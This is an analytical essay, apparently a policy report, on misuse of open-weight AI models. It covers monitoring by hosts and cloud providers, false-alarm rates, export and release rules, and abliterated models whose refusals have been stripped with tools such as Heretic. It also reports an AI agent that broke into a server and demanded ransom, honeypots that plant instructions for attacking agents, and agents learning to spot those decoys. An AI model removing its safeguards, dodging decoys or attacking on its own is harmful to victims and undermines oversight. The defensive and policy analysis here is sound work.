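Ability could also rise much faster than the record suggests. Suppose an attack needs five steps and an attacker has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If a model raises the chance at each step fourfold, to 80%, the overall chance rises about a thousandfold, to 33%. If the model helps with only three of the steps and the two hands-on ones stay at 20%, the overall chance rises 64-fold. The Active Site trial found nothing close to a fourfold improvement at any step, so mid-2025 models had not caused such a jump.

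Contagion adds another threshold. If each case leads to R more on average, and R is below one, the expected number of cases from a single infection is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R).

That gives two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When R is above one, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can grow until people change their behaviour or become immune. An attacker who moves from an agent that barely spreads to one that spreads well therefore doesn't go through a long series of slightly larger attacks. Alexander's idea that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly fits agents that harm only the people they reach directly, but it fits contagious agents much less well.

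Governments might also miss the warning from a failed attempt, which may look like an ordinary illness or an accident. If the attacker ran a model privately, investigators may never learn that AI was involved. Arrests and refused DNA orders are better early signs than casualties, but only if someone keeps a record of them.

A laboratory trial could give warning before any attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. But the results would have to come much faster. Active Site finished its laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and published the results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. If open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones in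 biology, people could already be downloading an equally dangerous open-weight model by the time a trial on that schedule showed that a closed model was dangerous.

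## What monitoring can catch when a model runs privately

When someone runs a model on their own machine, nobody else sees the prompts or the answers. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the user can also switch off any watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output that might otherwise help investigators trace an attack to the model.

An attacker who runs a model privately still has to get the model and hardware to run it on, and the attack has to reach a victim. Other people may notice any of these steps.

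| Where someone might notice | Who runs it | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute models | Hugging Face and similar companies | Uploads, descriptions, download counts | What people do with a model, and copies shared elsewhere |
| Hosted models | Hosting companies | Requests, answers, customer accounts | Everyone who runs a model privately |
| Rented computers | Cloud companies | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Prompts, and anyone who owns the hardware |
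| The victim's network | The victim, or a security company it pays | Logins, commands, files opened, data leaving | The attacker's preparations |
| Physical materials | DNA makers and laboratory suppliers | Orders and customers | Software attacks, and people who already have the materials |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Who pays whom | Attackers who don't want money |

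Few attackers need all six. A fraudster who writes messages with a small model on a laptop might be visible only to a bank. Someone who uses a model as large as Kimi K3 to break into a company probably has to rent computers, and certainly has to act inside the victim's network.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internals that determines whether it refuses a request. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

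The number of language models without safety training has grown because free software can now remove that training. The law firm Akerman describes how a Financial Times journalist used one such tool, Heretic, to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, and that these have been downloaded 13 million times. The download count doesn't measure how many people have a copy, because one person may download many models, or the same one repeatedly.

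Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that refuses nothing will help with all of these, but the person who modified it may have wanted it for fiction or security research. Whether the model breaks the policy therefore depends on the uploader's intentions, which are easiest to judge from their description of it.

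In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without those words in its name. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models from other people that were openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others, which seem to break its policy just as clearly.

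Hugging Face could find most of the unrestricted models it hosts if it looked. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to identify those that aren't advertised as unrestricted. The paper uses public information on the site to map which models were made from which others and which datasets they were trained on. It then trains a program on a small number of hand-labelled models to infer which of the rest are unrestricted. For example, a model trained on data with the refusals deliberately removed probably won't refuse much. Uploaders could hide this by leaving out where a model came from, but other users would then have less reason to trust the model.

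Hugging Face has also relied on other people to report problems. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models the publication flagged and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders.

### What removal achieves

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone a finished copy. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool Heretic, replies that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". If removing the safeguards takes ten minutes, taking down the finished copies delays a competent attacker by about ten minutes, but it may stop people who wouldn't think of removing the safeguards themselves or couldn't get the software to work.

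People can also upload a model to another site when one site bans it. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The payment companies' pressure changed Civitai's rules, but the models stayed available.

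If every large site banned a model, people could still share it directly with one another. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that works this way, so no company has a central copy to delete. At the end of November, the archive listed 33 models, 23 of them with refusals removed. A file shared this way stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it, but disappears if everyone stops. Pirate Face, a public file-sharing site, therefore exaggerates when it promises links to open models that nobody can take down.

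The 33 models in the members' archive together take up about 936 gigabytes, less than Kimi K3 alone. Volunteers can easily keep thousands of copies of a small model, but few people have the storage and internet connection to share the largest ones. Removing modified copies of a very large model may therefore work better than removing those of a small one, at least while few people have the equipment to modify the large model themselves.

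### Companies that host models

A hosting company can see much more than a distribution site, because the customer's requests pass through its servers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Such a company could catch attackers like the ransomware affiliates who reached their models through OpenRouter.

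A company that can monitor its customers may not do so. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies hosting the model stopped it. Hugging Face could filter requests to Spaces, the free model demonstrations on its website, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found almost no safeguards on them. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that 3% of tools had any moderation.

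Some hosts sell access to open-weight models with the safeguards already removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one that charges a subscription, markets its service to security testers, among others, and advertises that it keeps no data by default. Its customers therefore don't have to run a model privately and may leave little more than a payment record.

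### Why most alerts are false

Even a conscientious host has trouble picking out customers who are planning serious harm, because there are so few of them. Suppose ten of a company's one million users are planning such harm, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning serious harm | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
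| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,009 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 identifies an attacker, although the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. If the company closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers to stop nine attackers.

The detector is still useful. If a person needs half an hour to check each alert, checking the whole list takes about 500 hours, or three months of one employee's time. A company with a million users can afford that to find nine people planning serious harm. It could also run a second automatic check before anyone reviews the alerts. If that check caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the innocent ones, 18 alerts would remain, about eight of them real.

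The second check helps this much only if it uses different information from the first. A security researcher's requests look like an attacker's, so two programs that both read the requests will tend to make the same mistake. The closed models that refused to read Hugging Face's attack log made this kind of mistake. Checking the customer's identity could have corrected it, but a second reading of the log probably couldn't have.

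A better detector doesn't help the company catch attackers who aren't its customers. If five of the ten attackers run models privately, the company can catch 90% of the other five, or 4.5 on average, so overall detection falls from 90% to 45%. Even a perfect detector would find only five of the ten attackers.

Attackers use hosted models because they are convenient, but better detection by hosts may also push more of them to run models privately. The most careful and skilled attackers, who may also be the most dangerous, will probably leave first. However, running a strong model privately is slower or more expensive, and attackers who rent computers to do it create another record.

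### Sellers of computing power

The largest open-weight models need so much memory that many attackers who want to use one will rent chips from a cloud company and run their own software on them.

The cloud company knows who is paying and how much they use, but it doesn't normally look at what they are doing. Some researchers want these companies to run "know your customer" checks, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a company would establish who really owns the customer's business, who its key staff are and what it wants the computers for. The company could then count each customer's hours and give a warning near a set limit, without reading any of the customer's data.

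*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for measuring a customer's use:

computing used = peak speed of each chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips.

An attacker who rents 32 chips for 48 hours, each running at 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, can perform about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 6,000 times as many. Limits designed to catch companies training large models would therefore miss somebody using one to break into a hospital.

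A usage limit low enough to catch the attacker would also catch many other customers. At the $64 an hour that Hyperstack charged for 32 chips, the two-day rental costs about $3,100, which a small software company might easily spend in a week. If cloud companies questioned only customers who used more than 1,000 chip-hours, the attacker could avoid questions by using 768 at one company on the first day and 768 at another on the second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that cloud companies would probably have to share information to prevent this. It also suggests reports to the US government twice a year, which may be enough to enforce export rules but is much too slow to interrupt a two-day attack.

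Cloud companies could look for unusual patterns of use instead. Searching code for vulnerabilities, for example, takes a lot of computing, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that such use is unlikely to stand out. Defenders run the same searches, and in 2026 thousands of companies started doing so at the same time.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models while people use them. Large companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, but Ansari judges them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. None is adequate if a state runs the model itself. Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

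These checks are therefore most useful against moderately skilled criminals who rent from ordinary companies. A verified name also helps after an attack. If investigators trace the attack to a rented server, the cloud company can tell them who paid, unless the attacker used a stolen identity or somebody else's account.

### Payments and materials

Criminals who want money have to receive it, so banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can catch them whether or not they used a model. These companies can freeze a fraudster's takings or trace a ransom, but they can do little about a spy who copies files or a terrorist who wants no payment. Screening by suppliers of physical materials, such as synthetic DNA, may stop someone planning a biological attack, but it doesn't help against fraud or hacking.

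Payment companies also influence what models people can get, as the Civitai case shows. They can act quickly because they need no new law, but relying on them gives a few private companies power over what others may publish. They don't have to explain their decisions in court, and a site that loses its payment service may have to close long before it could win an appeal.

### Detection by behaviour

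The most reliable place to detect a software attack is the network under attack. An intruder has to log in, find the machines on it, gain more access and open or copy files. Security software can learn a network's normal activity and raise an alert when, for example, an account that usually reads three files a day opens 3,000. This works whether the attacker is using a closed model, an unrestricted model on a private machine or no model at all.

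Hugging Face detected the July intrusion this way, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), a language model connected signals that the company would otherwise have overlooked among its everyday alerts. Connecting signals also partly addresses the base-rate problem, because an odd login is usually innocent by itself but rarely so when a new administrator account and a large transfer of data follow it.

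An AI-run attack may even be easier to notice, because the agent takes so many actions. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that the intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an alert that somebody follows up. After 700 actions, the chance that somebody has noticed is about 50%, and after 10,000 it is almost certain. A patient attacker who needs only 50 actions has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. Attackers can tell their agents to work slowly and quietly, but then they lose much of the speed that made the agents attractive.

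This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the intruder still had a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. In another reported case, which the security company Sysdig called JADEPUFFER, an AI agent broke into a server, encrypted files and demanded a ransom without human instructions. Investigators recognised what had happened only after the damage was done. No public figures show how often behavioural detection stops AI-run attacks in time.

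Many victims also have nobody monitoring their security alerts. A dental practice's software may raise the right alert at 2 a.m. on Saturday, but nobody reads it until Monday. The British government has started a programme called Cyber Shield to deploy AI-driven defences nationally, which might help if it reaches organisations of that size.

### Decoys for AI agents

Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are fake machines or files with no legitimate use. Almost anyone who accesses one is an intruder or got there by mistake, so its alerts are far more reliable than those of a detector that watches ordinary customers. If a honeypot gets ten visits a year and eight are attacks, a defender can investigate all ten.

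AI agents may follow instructions hidden in the text they read, which makes them easier to trap. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind an attack, reviews decoys that use such instructions to make an agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. Other decoys keep the agent busy with believable but false responses. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring autonomous attackers into an isolated "shadow" copy of a system, where they can do no harm.

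If researchers can reliably recognise a model by its behaviour, investigators might at last be able to count the attacks that involve open-weight models without seeing the attackers' prompts. Modified models may be harder to recognise, since anyone with the weights can change how a model behaves.

Attackers can learn to avoid decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent identified common decoys, known as honeypots, 19% of the time, but 97% when its instructions told it what to look for. Defenders will have to keep changing their decoys. Even so, an attacker who suspects any machine could be fake has to spend time checking, and may avoid some real machines by mistake.

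### Customer checks, privacy and power

Checking customers' identities affects many people who have done nothing wrong. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that critics consider such checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. Reading what customers ask a model is more intrusive still. People ask models about illnesses, lawsuits and their employers' secrets, and a company that stores all of this becomes a target for theft. One compromise is to scan requests automatically and keep a record only when a highly accurate detector finds signs of a particular kind of misuse. In the example above, the company would keep records on about 1,009 people instead of a million.

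Checks on the people who download open models would be much harder to justify. Just Security argues that they would destroy the main benefit of open access and do little about misuse at home. They would also be easy to evade, because one approved person could pass the file to others. A cloud company can enforce its checks more easily, because it can stop providing computers to a customer who lies.

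Customer checks also have to be in place before they are needed. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. If the company had already known who its customers were, it might have been able to cut off fewer of them, but it would also have held a list of their nationalities that some governments would want to see.

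A government that can search everyone's requests for signs of terrorism can search them for signs of protest just as easily. Independent courts, short limits on how long companies keep records, and public reports on how often officials ask for those records would reduce this danger. These safeguards work only if the government respects them, and a later government may choose to ignore them.

Strict rules in one country also push some attackers to another. If a quarter of attackers move to hosts abroad that monitor nobody, a detector that catches 90% of those who stay catches 67.5% of all attackers. If nine in ten move, it catches 9%, while the innocent customers who stay give up as much privacy as before. Governments should therefore start with checks that many countries would accept, such as verifying who rents large numbers of chips, and require companies to share warnings about customers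 they have turned away for good reason.

The only way to see what happens on private machines is to monitor them, and Bostrom's case for surveillance of everyone eventually leads to this. With the same detector and the same share of attackers, monitoring 100 million people would wrongly flag about 100,000. Attackers could also remove the monitoring software from their computers or use other ones, so monitoring would catch far fewer than 90% of them and would mostly cover people who had no reason to avoid it.

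## Whether restricting release would reduce the danger

Once a model is running on somebody's own computer, monitoring can't show what they do with it. Governments have more influence earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights. In summer 2026 the US government considered banning Chinese open-weight models but did not. That autumn China, whose companies make most of the leading open-weight models, proposed export rules that could cover them.

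### Options from weakest to strongest

| Option | What it involves | Would it keep a dangerous model from a criminal? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Government tests a model before release if the developer agrees | Only if the developer acts on a bad result |
| Staged release | Selected users get the model first and the weights follow | For as long as the delay lasts |
| Ability threshold | Developer may not publish the weights of a model that is too capable in set tests | Yes, if every capable developer obeys |
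| Liability | Victims or the state can sue a developer or host | Only by making companies more careful |
| Limits on hosting or use | Companies or public bodies may not run certain models | No, because anyone can still download the file |
| Export controls | Sending weights or chips abroad requires a licence | Not once the weights are public, though chip controls can slow later models |
| Ban | Nobody may publish or use the models | Not if the criminal has a copy or can get one abroad |

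Staged release gives defenders more time, though Z.AI's two-week delay was too short to help much. If a law made developers wait six months between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, defenders would have about eleven months, including the open-weight lag of about five months. They would have less time if a developer not covered by the law published an equally capable model sooner.

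Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish weights only after showing that they could keep the risks low. A regulator who sets a threshold for release has to test the model as a criminal would use it, without its refusals and after extra training. The regulator also has to leave a margin, because people keep improving a model after its release. If the limit is a 10% success rate on a simulated attack, and users could later double a model's rate with better tools, the developer should hold back any model that scores above 5%.

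A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check but less useful. GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building exploits, although Z.AI had only given the same base model more post-training. A rule based on total computing power might have treated the two models almost alike.

Liability lets developers decide whether to release a model but can make them pay for the harm it causes. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm if they had neglected safety precautions. The governor vetoed it after what Just Security calls an intense backlash. The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a small company. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million. A developer with only $100 million to lose would expect to lose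 only $1 million, and one with no assets in the country might ignore the threat.

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argued that weights mostly serve as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people also use to exchange ideas. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But they consider limits on open release a form of prior restraint (stopping publication in advance), which American courts rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the question is unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Such protections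 usually include short deadlines for officials and a quick appeal to a court.

### US policy before the July dispute

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. In line with this recommendation, the Biden administration's export rules of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

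The Trump administration publicly supported open models, but some officials wanted to limit Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they considered four measures in 2025. One was to put several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. The others were an official warning about Chinese developers, supply-chain rules, and an order making American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who didn't want to slow innovation stopped all four. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that a committee of several agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration didn't go ahead.

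In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two American models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government had previously applied such controls only to chips, according to Lawfare. Harvard Law Review notes that it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Open weights raise a different legal problem, because US export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public.

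Kimi K3 revived the push against Chinese models in July. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some Americans also doubted that distillation was the main explanation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball of OpenAI as one of them.

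The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that US officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warned that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, since people could download the weights and run them privately.

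### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI signed after the first version came out.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They accept that developers lose control of a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

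The letter doesn't mention China, although Chinese models were the ones at risk of a ban. Its security argument for open models also covers only software. It never mentions biology, where defenders have much less to gain from running the same model as an attacker.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He thought a ban would stop American businesses from using the models but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This seems right about a ban on use, but a rule against publishing dangerous weights could affect criminals too.

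Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI for military dominance or repression, which it could do with a model it never publishes. Misuse by criminals and terrorists comes second. He proposed three measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

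Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He rejected their assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population would take years. The Active Site trial found no large effect of this kind from mid-2025 models, but his point that defence is slow is well supported, since vaccines and better ventilation take a long time.

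Both sides favour testing, but the signatories want protections introduced after harm has been demonstrated, whereas Amodei wants compulsory tests before release. The difference matters more for open-weight models, because a government that waits for harm can restrict only later releases, while the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in AI, and The State of AI points out that it would sell considerably more if thousands of companies ran their own models than if five companies ran models for everybody. Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that many signatories wanted to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers also benefit from competition. Michele Catasta, president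 of Replit, a coding company that signed, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Mozilla and the Linux Foundation signed too, though as nonprofits they had less to gain.

Anthropic would also benefit from its own proposals. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, and it already does much of the testing it wants the law to require. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly.

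The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Restrictions can stop short of a ban, so the report doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, but it makes OpenAI's signature on the letter look awkward. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

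### What Washington did next

After the companies protested, the administration set the ban aside and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August it showed the leading developers a framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, while open-weight models are exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework does not restrict open models after release.

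Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exemption: a review of safeguards achieves little if users can remove them, and the exemption may encourage American companies to publish more models. The first is unconvincing. If users can remove safeguards, testers should measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a ban would be a terrible idea but that open models shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce foreseeable risks.

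The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials could still review an open-weight model if its abilities rose sharply. The administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Uren wrote in July that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not done so over distillation. Zhou describes narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies may buy and Anthropic's new technical defences against distillation. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and others had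 obtained restricted American chips. The software industry evidently doesn't think the threat of restrictions has passed, since one of its trade groups was still urging Congress in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### EU and US state law

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Developers of models that powerful must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the voluntary code for complying with the Act encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to companies that build on the model. The Act also covers foreign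 developers who offer models in the EU, though regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws cover open-weight models, but neither prohibits publishing weights. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer can publish an equally capable model with fewer obligations.

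### China's position

Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and some observers took this as a promise that China would keep publishing weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about security and control, and thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

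On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not providing access through an interface on the developer's servers. The draft would ban all exports of some technologies, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

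Someone worried about misuse might also treat released models differently from hosted ones, because developers can monitor only the models they host. However, China's stated aim is to keep core technology from leaking out. Officials could therefore approve the release of a model that helps criminals abroad, as long as it doesn't reveal technology they want to protect.

The controls look light so far. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also said that companies could carry on selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month.

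### Could a national rule work?

The main objection to restricting release is that a national law doesn't bind foreign developers and can't recall copies already downloaded. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. But GLM-5.2 was much less capable at hacking than Anthropic's Mythos, so the restriction still withheld some hacking capability. The objection is strongest against a US law that covers only American open-weight developers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so such a law would hardly change what attackers can download.

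Supporters of restriction reply that only a few companies can make a leading model, so a government needs to persuade only a few. Suppose five developers could publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying a rule against it. The chance that all five obey is 0.9^5, or about 59%, compared with 12% for 20 developers. Having so few developers therefore helps a great deal, but not for long. The five would have to obey again for each new generation of models, and the chance that they all do so three times running is about 21%. More companies will also be able to reach any fixed level of ability as it becomes cheaper, which is why Helen Toner called the gain temporary. A temporary gain is still worth having if defenders use the time.

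The Chinese government has authority over most of those few companies, so a rule on publishing weights would need its agreement. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Uren suspects that China will eventually restrict open weights on its own, because it has little interest in letting anyone download a powerful hacking tool. An agreement on hacking would be harder to negotiate than one on biological weapons, because the US and Chinese governments hack each other.

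Chip controls don't need China's consent. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a quarter of its rival's chips would reach that ability 16 months later, other things being equal. The measured lags are much shorter, which better post-training, distillation and access to restricted chips could all help explain. The controls also can't affect models that developers have already trained. A US government commission quoted in *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026) notes that the controls mainly target training, whereas open models reduce the computing people need to use AI.

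The United States could also let American companies use a foreign model only if it had passed safety tests. A developer that wants American customers would then have a reason to test its models. But if a model failed and the developer published the weights anyway, criminals would still have access to it even though American businesses couldn't legally use it.

### The costs of restriction

Restriction gives more power to the companies and governments that decide who may use the best models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials could use safety reviews to punish companies they dislike. It notes that the June restrictions came soon after a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over military use of Claude, though that timing doesn't prove a political motive. Foreign customers lost both models overnight for reasons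 they couldn't influence. A hospital that relied on one of them to check its software would have had to find a replacement, but it could have kept using a model whose weights were on its own servers.

The Stimson Center also argues that limiting access takes money and attention away from fixing weak systems. It points out that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The cut would hurt defenders, but it isn't clear that restrictions on models led to the proposal. Project Glasswing limited access and paid for repairs at the same time, so governments don't have to choose between them.

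Brookings argues that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, foreign users who want a model they can run themselves would probably choose a Chinese one.

Restricting release would also hinder outside researchers. TamperBench used the weights of 21 models to test how well safeguards withstand tampering, and nobody could have run the same attacks through an ordinary customer account. A law could give approved researchers access to restricted weights, but a developer with a say in who is approved might turn away its critics.

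A narrow ability threshold would avoid most of these drawbacks at first, because it would cover only a few of the most capable models. For hacking, the drawbacks would grow every year. A model that writes better software usually also becomes better at finding and exploiting flaws, so a fixed threshold for hacking ability would eventually cover most models worth using for programming. Regulators would then have to raise the threshold or forbid a large share of useful open models. In biology, a developer can leave much of the dangerous material out of the training data and still publish a good general model, so maintaining a threshold would have much smaller drawbacks. It would also delay the kind of attack for which defenders need the most time.
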